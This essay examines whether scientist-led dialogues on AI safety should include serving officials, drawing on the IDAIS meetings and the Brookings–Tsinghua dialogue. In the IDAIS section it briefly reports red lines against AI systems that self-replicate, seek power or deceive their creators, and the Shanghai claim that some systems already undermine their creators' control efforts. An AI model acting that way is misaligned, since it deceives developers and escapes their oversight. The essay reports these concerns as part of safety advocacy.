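# Whether scientist dialogues on AI safety should include serving government officials

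## The tracks of diplomacy and the case for and against seating officials

Track 2 diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between people from different countries, often rival ones, who hold no government post. Scientists from China and the West have held such talks since 2023 on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One venue is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that has produced public statements. Such statements may contain red lines, meaning capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that must never be allowed.

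A dialogue's convenor is the organisation that designs it, invites the participants and raises the money. The convenor must decide whether to invite serving officials, meaning people who hold a government post at the time of the meeting. If they attend, the meeting counts as Track 1.5. Some convenors exclude officials in the hope of franker talk and bolder statements. Others want governments to act on the result, so they include officials and accept that the talk and statements will be somewhat more cautious.

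In *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), the London institute Chatham House argued that exchanges led by scientists can take some of the politics out of AI safety, but that their potential depends on how the findings reach policymaking. It added that scientific venues are not inherently immune to political influence.

### The three tracks and their borders

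Track 1 means official talks between governments, in which delegates speak for their states. Track 1.5 means unofficial talks that serving officials join, usually in a private capacity, alongside people from outside government. Track 2 means unofficial talks among people outside government, some of whom may be former officials or may advise the state. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines the tracks in much the same way in a 2019 primer.

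Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the phrase "Track Two". Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* dates it to 1981, and CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021) dates it to 1980. Montville called official diplomacy Track One, so all unofficial diplomacy became Track Two. He defined it as "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations" that aims to develop strategies, influence opinion and organise resources in ways that might help resolve a conflict. His definition doesn't specify whether an official may take part unofficially, and usage has differed since.

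The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of strategic-studies institutes that dates from 1993, for example, regards itself as a Track 2 body. But its founders wanted officials to take part in their private capacity, as Ball and Kwa recount in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2010), which makes it Track 1.5 by USIP's definitions. According to USIP's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, some scholars instead classify diplomacy by function and apply "track I" to any direct contact between the parties that seeks an agreement, whoever conducts it.

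The Founders Pledge report *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* generally avoids the term Track 1.5 because many Track 2 meetings amount to the same thing in practice. Participants often arrive with instructions from their governments and brief them afterwards, and official observers sometimes sit in on meetings labelled Track 2. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises donors, has funded several such dialogues.

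A rule that outsiders can check is still useful, and the simplest is whether anyone in the room holds a government post on the day of the meeting. Under this rule, a retired general or a professor who advises a ministry can attend a Track 2 meeting, but a serving diplomat makes it Track 1.5 even if she speaks only for herself. The rule is a poor measure of how close participants are to power. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties on average than their American counterparts, even where nobody officially represents a state. They point to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of AI models that receives money from both the central and municipal governments.

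Two conventions allow officials to attend unofficial meetings. The first is that they speak in a private capacity, so what they say binds no institution. The second is the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend a norm of this kind for AI safety dialogues, partly because it lets people talk more freely and partly because it avoids controversy over who first made a good proposal. They concede that it weakens accountability, and they suspect it could do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

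The Rule limits what participants repeat outside the meeting. It doesn't protect speakers from those in the room, and the argument about seating officials is largely about whether they should hear the discussion firsthand.

### The argument for keeping officials out

If a deputy director in a foreign ministry wondered aloud whether her government might accept a cap on the size of AI training runs, the foreign participants would have good reason to record it as a signal from her government, even if she had said she was speaking in a private capacity. She knows this, so she keeps to positions her ministry has already cleared or stays silent.

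The other participants then adjust to the official's presence. A professor whose grants, promotion or travel depend on the same government will hesitate to criticise its policy in front of her. Foreign participants start to address her ministry through her, and the discussion of a shared problem becomes more like a negotiation. When the group drafts its text, it leaves out sentences that would embarrass her ministry, perhaps without anyone having objected to them.

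In USIP's primer, Jennifer Staats supports a mild version of this, writing that the absence of officials "can sometimes lead to more open discussions" and can make it easier to get past an impasse. Participants outside government usually know their government's position but need not defend it. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, likewise credit Track 2 with more flexible discussion of new or sensitive issues. Neither source measures the effect. Staats also says that Track 1.5 lets officials go beyond government talking points, so if she is right on both counts, including officials may help them speak more freely but make other participants less open.

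CSCAP offers some evidence about the later steps. Sheldon Simon, whose 2002 study Ball and Kwa reprint, noticed that CSCAP's specialists tended to confine their ideas to what they believed governments would accept. Herman Kraft, in the same volume, describes an "autonomy dilemma" in which closeness to governments gives Track 2 institutes their influence but also weakens their ability to criticize. Both observations partly support the argument for excluding officials. However, Simon's specialists limited their ideas because of what they believed about governments, and those beliefs could limit them just as much if no officials attended. Kraft's worry concerns the standing ties between institutes and states, including the government-run institutes among the members, and excluding officials from meetings would not end those ties.

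The interviews behind the Founders Pledge report also suggest that Chinese participants are likely to read out prepared statements that follow the party line in formal sessions and to speak more candidly in side conversations. Its author suspects this is because formal sessions are easy to monitor and participants need to put the official position on record. Organisers told him that both sides expect participants to collect information and brief their governments, whether or not officials attend. Excluding officials therefore removes only one of several audiences. How much more candid this makes participants depends on whether they fear an official in the room more than the report that somebody will write anyway.

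### The argument for letting them in

An official who attends the discussion hears the reasoning behind the conclusion that a two-page summary would give, including which objections came up, who gave way, and which alternatives the group considered and dropped. Founders Pledge similarly argues that, in dialogues generally, a shorter route to decision-makers leaves fewer chances for someone to misread or oversimplify an idea.

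The official can also tell the scientists what is feasible. Otherwise, researchers could spend a year on a proposal without finding out that it needs a legal power no agency has, or that it duplicates something already under negotiation. USIP notes that officials, in turn, can try out a tentative policy idea, or "trial balloon", and improve it before it enters the official process.

Afterwards the official can take the idea to colleagues and argue for it in meetings closed to outsiders. CSCAP's founders had this in mind. They wanted independence so that discussion would be free, but they also thought official involvement would attract government resources and get the work a hearing. According to Ball, they believed that an idea's chances of being implemented should count as much as its merit.

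Seating an official may not help. The official may be too junior to matter, may change jobs within months, or may leave unpersuaded and warn colleagues off. An official also takes a seat that could have gone to someone else, and Xu and Sun complain that foreign-policy and military professionals already outnumber technical experts in Track 2 dialogues on AI.

A dialogue can also reach government through former officials. The Founders Pledge report quotes a former official from a US–China dialogue on AI and biological risks, who described going to old colleagues to "basically debrief over a beer". If former officials can relay most of what serving officials would, the case for including serving officials has to rest on what else they add.

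### Four outcomes that need separate treatment

Disputes about including officials tend to conflate four things that a convenor might want. Candour means that participants say what they think. The strength of a text is how specific and demanding it is. The text is usually a consensus statement that participants publish under their own names at the end of a dialogue. Transfer means that governments use a dialogue's ideas in their decisions. Freedom from vetting means that no government, and no institution answerable to one, has approved who attends, what they discuss or what they sign.

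A frank meeting may not produce a strong public statement, because the Chatham House Rule keeps remarks anonymous outside the meeting but cannot do the same for signatures. A scientist may tell colleagues in private that her own country's leading laboratory is reckless, then refuse to sign a much milder sentence because people at home will see her name on it. Participants can also read prepared remarks at one another for two days and still sign a strong text if a small group wrote it beforehand, or if its demands fall on companies and not on their own governments. A bold statement is therefore weak evidence that a meeting was frank, and the frankest meetings may publish nothing.

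Vetting does not necessarily depend on whether officials attend, either. A state can approve the participants in a meeting that none of its officials attends, and Founders Pledge holds that participants from the Chinese party-state always need the Communist Party's permission. Where such permission is required, excluding officials may make the discussion more candid without reducing vetting.

### The break-even condition

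Suppose that a convenor cares only about what governments do with a published text. Let *s* be the strength of the text, measured by the good it would do if governments acted on it, and let *q* be the chance that they act. The expected value of the text is *q* × *s*. With a subscript 1 for a meeting with officials and 0 for the same meeting without them, seating officials pays when

*q*₁ × *s*₁ > *q*₀ × *s*₀, or equally when *q*₁ / *q*₀ > *s*₀ / *s*₁.

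The chance of action has to grow by a larger factor than the one by which the text weakens.

In an example with invented numbers, scientists meeting without officials produce a text of strength 10, and governments have a 3% chance of acting on it, so its expected value is 0.3. If including officials lowers the strength to 6, *q* must exceed 0.3 / 6, or 5%, for the expected value to be higher. If the strength falls only to 9, *q* must exceed about 3.3%, and if it falls to 3, *q* must exceed 10%.

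Because the condition compares ratios, the starting value of *q* matters a good deal. If governments almost always ignore a dialogue, a gain of two percentage points in *q* can justify a weaker text. If *q* started at 30%, it would have to rise above 50% to justify the same weakening.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Nobody has a unit for *s*. The example assumes that a text of strength 6 does 60% of the good of a text of strength 10, but a single qualifying phrase can turn a red line into an aspiration and leave it nearly worthless. *s* and *q* also depend on each other, since governments act more readily on a text that asks for less. A convenor could get that part of the gain from a modest text written at an all-scientist meeting, so it should not count in favour of seating officials. Finally, *q* should include only action that governments would not have taken anyway.

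Comparing the texts that dialogues publish leaves out the relationships that participants form and use for years afterwards. It also leaves out statements that never appeared, either because officials could not be associated with them or because the group saw no point in trying. Such a comparison may therefore understate the drawbacks of having officials present.

Transfer can also happen without any text. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea and sent signals through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues. The signals reached the Department of Defense, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This account rests on one unnamed person's memory, but if it is accurate, the dialogues did something valuable even though *q* × *s* would equal zero.

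### How ideas reach governments

The quantity *q* depends on the routes between a meeting and a ministry. USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues Evidence Review Paper* draws on a 2016 review of more than 100 dialogue projects, which treats transfer as the way effects on participants spread to other people and practices. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) describes ideas, and sometimes people, moving into official diplomacy.

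Founders Pledge gives the fullest account, with seven theories of change, by which it means explanations of how a dialogue might reduce risk:

- Dialogues exchange information and build trust, which can correct a rival's fears about capabilities and intentions.
- They solve technical problems for governments that lack the time or expertise, a service that the report calls a "diplomatic subsidy".
- They train experts whom governments later hire.
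- They prepare or supplement Track 1 talks.
- They keep work alive when an election or a quarrel interrupts official contact.
- They bring a neglected danger to the attention of several governments at once.
- They provide back channels in a crisis.

The report's author considers the sixth the strongest. His main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain in 1957. He relies on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argued that the concentration of power in the Soviet Union helped Pugwash because a scientist who won over the general secretary could prevail against strong institutional opposition. The author says that whether this carries over to China is a major uncertainty.

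Pugwash also provides the report's best example of problem-solving. American and Soviet negotiators were deadlocked over manned inspections to detect secret nuclear tests, and Pugwash participants proposed sealed "black box" seismic detectors instead. Two senior American officials credited the idea with a breakthrough toward the Limited Test Ban Treaty, although governments never used the detectors.

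None of the seven mechanisms strictly requires a serving official in the room. They require a link to government, which can be a private briefing, a written readout, a friendship with someone in office or a participant's later appointment to a government job. Many participants in the workshops that the Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman held for Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s later became official negotiators. The fifth mechanism favours outsiders, because academics keep their posts when a change of government removes officials. However, Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking, and it tells donors to ask convenors for a transfer plan.

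The report lays out possibilities, and its author says it only partly validates the theories. Founders Pledge also has a stake in the answer, since it has made or advised on grants to several dialogues and recommends the organisation that houses IDAIS. For a statistical comparison of the tracks, the report cites Tobias Böhmelt's work on conflict mediation, which found that official mediation generally did better than unofficial mediation and that combining tracks was about 1.2 times as effective as the official track alone. The report's author calls this weak evidence because easier conflicts may attract more mediators. The comparison also concerns separate tracks running in parallel, rather than officials and scientists meeting together.

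Research on that arrangement is scarce. Guest and colleagues based their advice on the Track 2 literature and had the impression that there is less literature on Track 1.5. Even the Track 2 handbooks they used deal mainly with violent conflict, often between groups within one country. One exception is *Unofficial international conflict resolution*, in which Nan, Druckman and Horr (2009) compared 24 unofficial initiatives on seven variables. They found that "Track 1½" practice does differ from Track 2, which is evidence against the view that the label marks no real difference. But they chose initiatives they considered high in quality, and sorting these by similarity cannot show whether an official's presence made any of them more candid or more effective.

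## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists draft before officials arrive

At IDAIS, scientists write and agree on a statement among themselves before officials hear it. In terms of the break-even condition, this should keep the strength of the text, *s*, where an all-scientist meeting would have left it, so any rise in *q*, the chance that governments act, is a gain. Officials who hear only the result may, however, raise *q* by less than officials who helped write it. The approach works only if the text is finished before the officials arrive and meeting them makes some difference to what their governments do.

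### The guide behind the design

Guest and colleagues published their guide for organisers of AI safety dialogues on 31 October 2023, the date that IDAIS also gives for its first meeting. Fynn Heide, one of the three authors, was then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He later founded the Safe AI Forum with Conor McGurk, and it now runs IDAIS. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS's own website.

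The guide deals mainly with dialogues about catastrophic risk from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The participants come from at least American and Chinese institutions, most have a technical background, and none officially represents a government. This last condition allows serving officials to attend in a private capacity, because they would represent only themselves, although their presence would make the meeting Track 1.5.

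Guest and colleagues expected such a group to come to agree on what its members' institutions and countries should do about AI safety, and then to encourage them to do it. Their precedent was the "epistemic community", a kind of international expert network that seems to have helped nuclear arms control. They made no separate case for leaving officials out. The closest they came was a footnote saying that in meetings between governments, the governments would choose whom to send, the talk would tend towards negotiation, and the Chatham House Rule would be unusual. Those points concern Track 1 and don't cover what would happen if two or three officials joined thirty scientists in a private capacity.

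The guide argues that most participants should be technical because technical problems more often have answers that people can work towards together, and the habit of working together may carry over to policy talks, where disagreements are harder to resolve. It also cites Paul Berg, the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA. Berg thought that discussing technical ways to reduce the risk had kept the scientists engaged in the rest of the meeting.

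Guest and colleagues presented this as a choice of scope and did not rank the formats. They expected other kinds of dialogue to help too, and welcomed the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to hold. They acknowledged having limited experience with safety dialogues. They also warned that officials might suspect participants of conducting foreign policy without authority, and that a backlash could cost participants influence. Telling officials promptly what the group has agreed may ease that suspicion.

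IDAIS has departed from the guide on location. Guest and colleagues recommended neutral ground in countries on fairly good terms with both the United States and China, such as Singapore and Switzerland. IDAIS has met three times in Europe and twice in China. The meetings in China were not on neutral ground, but they made senior Chinese officials easier to meet, and the organisers report meeting such officials only there.

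### Five meetings

| Meeting | Dates | Hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Shared understanding of the risks |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
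| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception and loss of control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, teaches at Tsinghua University. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the event. One aim listed in its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, is to "inform intergovernmental processes".

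The Oxford signatories wanted mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models, and procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe ones, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's database of AI governance documents (*IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*, 2023). They also told governments to "rein in reckless competition" and asked for an international process to coordinate policy on advanced AI (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

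The organisers describe no session with officials at Oxford. They relied on timing instead, since the British summit opened the next day. That left governments very little time to use the statement, because diplomats had presumably settled most of the summit's declaration by then.

On the first day of the Beijing meeting, scientists compared research agendas, discussed possible regulation and agreed on a statement, according to FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can autonomously copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. They also listed measures to prevent violations.

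On the second day, the scientists presented these red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The organisers write that "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". They do not name the officials or their ministries, so outsiders cannot tell whether those officials had any authority over AI.

In Beijing, the scientists drafted separately from government officials but not from industry. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the red lines. Employees may hesitate to criticise their employer for the same reasons that professors hesitate to criticise a ministry, and the red lines would bind companies like these. The executives may have found the prohibitions easy to accept because they did not think their own models were close to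 having the forbidden abilities.

The participants in Venice took the red lines as given and worked on how to enforce them. Gardels printed their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that co-hosted the meeting, and considered the result the group's most substantive consensus up to then.

The first recommendation is for an international body where national AI safety authorities would meet. The body would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires", or warning signs agreed in advance. Later it could set verification standards, which states could enforce on one another by, for instance, making market access depend on compliance.

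Developers would have to show their national authority that a system will not cross a red line. Most models would need only limited testing. A model above an "early-warning threshold", the capability level at which it might come close to a red line, would need a "safety case". A safety case is a reasoned demonstration that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low, and engineers already prepare them in other safety-critical fields. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

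The signatories also proposed funds for independent research on safety and verification, which they said should eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Part of the money would go to methods that let states check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

The Venice group addressed states more gently than companies, even though no government was in charge of the drafting. It wrote that developers "must" demonstrate that their systems are safe, while states "should" agree on measures and mandate testing, and "could" demand expert approval of a safety case. The gentler wording may reflect caution about governments, but it may equally be because scientists have no standing to command a state.

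In the second half of the programme, the scientists presented the statement to policymakers and other experts and discussed with them how countries might carry it out. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), mentions "former heads of state", but the organisers name only one, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about AI systems that deceive their developers. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, attended along with Yao, Russell and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This claim is easier to challenge than a forecast because companies can dispute what is said about their existing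 products immediately.

They also asked developers to carry out rigorous safety evaluations and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke failures, and to monitor models before and after release. They wanted "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and they asked for research into systems that are safe by design. The organisers write that the scientists then took the statement to senior Chinese officials and senior executives of Chinese technology companies.

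In London the group met at the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded, published the full text of the statement in Chinese and English in its report *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and they considered some damage already likely. They expected the misuse of AI in biology to follow more slowly.

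The signatories' most demanding proposal was that governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. They wanted these thresholds fixed in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also wanted developers to check the identity of users of the most capable models and to give defenders early access, so that defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers found them.

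On biology, the signatories asked governments to require comprehensive screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. They advised developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

The London signatories made more detailed practical requests of governments than the Beijing signatories had, but asked for less restraint. Their text contains no new red line and describes the attackers as "non-state actors". The English version defines these as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The official Chinese translation describes them as actors without government authorisation. Both versions leave out a government's own use of AI for cyberattacks, and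 most governments can support stopping criminals and terrorists.

No account places government representatives in the drafting at either meeting, so something else must explain the shift from prohibitions to defence, and the obvious explanation is the change of subject. When meetings within a single series differ this much, it is harder to attribute a difference between two dialogues to the presence of officials.

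### Whether the text was finished first

The organisers give a clear order of events for two of the five meetings. In Beijing, the scientists agreed on a statement on the first day and met officials on the second. In Venice, they developed their statement in the first half of the event and presented it in the second. These are the organisers' own accounts, but nobody seems to have contradicted them.

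It is less clear whether the scientists in Shanghai finished drafting before they met officials. The dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July, and the organisers say only that the meetings with officials followed the technical discussions. On 24 July, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and the city's most senior official. If they brought the statement with them, it was finished or nearly finished by then.

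But the organisers don't name Chen among the officials who saw the statement, and city leaders also receive eminent scientists as a courtesy. Chen had another reason to receive Hinton, because the World AI Conference, an annual event that Chinese authorities help to organise, opened in Shanghai two days later. The date of the meeting therefore doesn't establish when the drafters finished the text. If they were still editing on 25 July, Hinton and Yao could have brought back Chen's reaction, though nothing indicates that they did.

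Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes scientists and governance experts drafting and signing the statement over the three days in London. Neither this account nor Tsinghua AIR's mentions officials at any stage. Both are short news items from institutes whose leaders took part, and they could easily have left out a private briefing. Officials may have come for an afternoon or not at all.

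No meeting is known to have brought in officials before the scientists drafted, but the organisers properly document this order only for Beijing and Venice. The Oxford and London meetings may have had no contact with officials.

Even where the order held, it gave the drafters limited protection. The scientists in Beijing presumably knew on the first day that they would meet Chinese officials on the second, and some of them live under the government those officials serve. They could have left out a sentence in advance to avoid an awkward moment. But the order does prevent an official from objecting to a draft line by line, or hearing which of her compatriots proposed a sentence she dislikes.

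Drafting without officials also has a drawback, because the scientists get no advice on what governments can do. An official in Venice might have asked who would pay for funds equal to a third of AI research and development spending, and the group might have replaced the figure with one that a finance ministry would discuss. The official might also have persuaded the group to drop a good idea. Since IDAIS meets repeatedly, officials' reactions to one statement can still inform the next. The step from red lines in Beijing to their enforcement in Venice would fit such a process, although the scientists would probably have turned to enforcement without prompting from officials.

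### Officials among the signatories

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, whose number rose from 19 at Oxford to 32 in Shanghai. Several worked for governments or government-run organisations, which complicates the idea that the dialogues exclude government.

Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, is listed as assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. If she held that post in September 2024, she was a serving official. Karine Perset, who signed at Oxford, is listed as acting head of the AI division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. OECD employees answer to many governments rather than serving a single one.

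In Shanghai, Wei Kai and Hu Naying signed as director and senior staff member of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They are closer to a ministry than a university professor is, though they do not make its policy. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, holds a university post and directs Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

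The listed titles may not be the ones people held when they signed. The Beijing list describes Hinton as a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize seven months after that meeting, so somebody has updated the biographies since. Ong and Perset may also have held other posts when they signed. Fu Ying and three others are listed without a post. One list omits Ya-Qin Zhang from the Venice signatories, while the other includes him.

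A signature doesn't prove that someone was there for the drafting, either. Robinson signed the Venice statement although, by the organisers' account, she joined only on the second day. Ong may have arrived with the policymakers that day and signed a text that others had written. In that case, the scientists drafted the statement before officials arrived, as intended, and a serving official then endorsed it. If Ong instead took part from the start, the Venice meeting was Track 1.5 throughout.

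Under both readings, an official of a national government could accept a statement that proposed an international body, market penalties and outside approval of AI models. This is some evidence against the fear that officials cannot be associated with bold texts, but it would be stronger if she worked for the US or Chinese government. Singapore is on fairly good terms with both, and few of the developers that such rules would restrain are based there.

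Former officials regularly took part in the series. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, signed at Oxford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, signed in Venice. They gave IDAIS some of what serving officials would bring, while its drafting sessions formally included almost no serving officials.

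The mix of participants also moved away from the guide's technical majority when the subject required it. By a rough count, half of the Venice signatories were computer scientists or worked in technical roles. The others came from law, diplomacy, think tanks and the organisers' own staff. Seven people, including all four convenors, signed all of the first four statements. Guest and colleagues had pointed out that repeated meetings strengthen relationships, while new participants create more of them.

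Zhou Bowen's name is not on the Shanghai list, although he attended as director of a laboratory that co-hosted the dialogue. Two of the laboratory's research scientists did sign. He may have had no objection to the text but not wanted to commit his institution, which a director's signature does more readily than a researcher's.

### What governments did with the statements

The strongest claim of influence comes from Ya-Qin Zhang. In the press release on the Venice meeting, he said IDAIS statements had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in forming policies and regulations. Zhang is one of the four convenors, so he has an interest in the series' reputation. He is also a prominent figure in Chinese AI who may hear things privately that are never published. But he named no government other than China's, and no law, regulation or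 official that could confirm the claim. When he made it, only the Oxford and Beijing statements had been out long enough for a government to use.

The reported enthusiasm of the officials in Beijing has the same weakness. Officials tend to be polite about what distinguished foreign guests present to them, and the organisers themselves reported the reaction. For the Shanghai meetings, the organisers describe what the scientists said but not how the officials responded.

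Stronger evidence would be an official document that cites an IDAIS statement or adopts a proposal unusual enough to trace back to one. General language about keeping AI under control is not enough. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, collected Chinese statements on cooperation in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. In one, President Xi Jinping warned the 2026 World AI Forum that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

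Parts of this resemble the Venice recommendations, which included early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness. But early warning and emergency response are also standard terms in disaster management, and many people outside IDAIS had been warning about loss of control. MIRI itself dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the Oxford meeting. IDAIS may have influenced Xi's advisers, but the resemblance can't show that they would have written anything different if IDAIS had never met.

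The scientists may also have influenced the action plan on AI governance produced by the World AI Conference in July 2025, which opened the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *Special Edition*, read the plan as a sign of growing sentiment that safety belongs in work on AI capacity-building and open source. It also noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified a body to implement it. Even if the scientists did influence the plan, it had no clear route to enforcement.

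The policy database ETO AGORA marks the Oxford statement as "enacted", but the statement was not officially adopted. The entry gives the same date for its proposal and its enactment, and attributes the enactment to a "multinational initiative or organization", which here can only mean IDAIS itself.

IDAIS could still have had influence through its participants without being cited. Bengio chairs the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which governments commissioned after the British summit. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, belonged to the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Ong could take what she had read in Venice back to her agency. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come through participants' private contact with their own institutions, and such contact would rarely produce a document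 that outsiders could find. Any such influence is also hard to credit to IDAIS, because Bengio and Zeng had access to these bodies whether or not they went to Beijing or Venice.

The organisers report two rounds of meetings with senior Chinese officials and none with senior American ones, although some of the unnamed policymakers in Venice may have been American. Agreement from Chinese officials would do little about the laboratories in the United States that build many of the most advanced systems. A convenor who wanted to copy the practice of drafting first and briefing afterwards would need to brief officials in Washington as well.

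## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, with former officials in place of serving ones

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The two teams publish their work separately and rely on the former officials among their members to pass ideas to serving officials. IDAIS, which began four years later, instead brings officials a finished statement.

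### Who takes part

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. People from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed three IDAIS statements, whether the two sides could hold regular talks. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the same event that the founders feared an arms race in which neither country understood what the other intended. They began with two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between two rivals and then spread.

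The teams meet about twice a year in third countries, and they met by video during the pandemic. Their fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, had over 40 participants (CISS 2026). The dialogue's funders have included the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice, and the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation (Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*).

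Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, has led the American team. Its other members have included a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force and an executive of the AI company Anthropic. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team and mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two of the 17 are retired senior colonels who worked at China's National Defense University, and others come from state think tanks. Most of the 17 study security, law or international relations. Only one, who runs a laboratory on human–computer interaction, is clearly a technical specialist, so lessons from this dialogue may not apply to a meeting of computer scientists.

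The organisers call the dialogue Track 2, but they haven't entirely excluded serving officials. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. They don't specify which rounds, if any, the observers attended or whether the observers spoke. Any round that an official observer attended was Track 1.5. The tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, was a borderline case because a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University helped to moderate a session (CISS (2024)). The dialogue can therefore show what former officials contribute, but it is a poor test of how people talk when no serving official can hear them.

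### What former officials add

A former under secretary of defense knows which offices would have to approve a proposal and what their lawyers would object to, and he probably still knows people there. But he can't commit the government to anything. If he tells the Chinese team that Washington might accept some limit on autonomous weapons, they learn what a well-informed American considers possible, and the State Department can truthfully say it has offered nothing.

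R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has also served in government, described the arrangement similarly in July 2026. He spoke in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast in which he and Ryan Hass, a former official who directs Brookings' China centre, discussed their seven years in the dialogue. Edelman said that people outside government "are not the government", for better and for worse. They can explore ideas on which the two countries' policies might overlap, while the governments keep "total deniability" and take up only what suits them. He had seen governments treat the work of a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity the same way.

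Edelman also said that officials depend on outsiders for detailed work because they don't have time to sit through a 100-hour dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question. He said a Track 2 dialogue should produce better ideas than governments would otherwise have, but he did not claim that it has better access than an official one. By his account, the two sides keep meeting because both have an interest in avoiding an unintended conflict, not because they trust each other.

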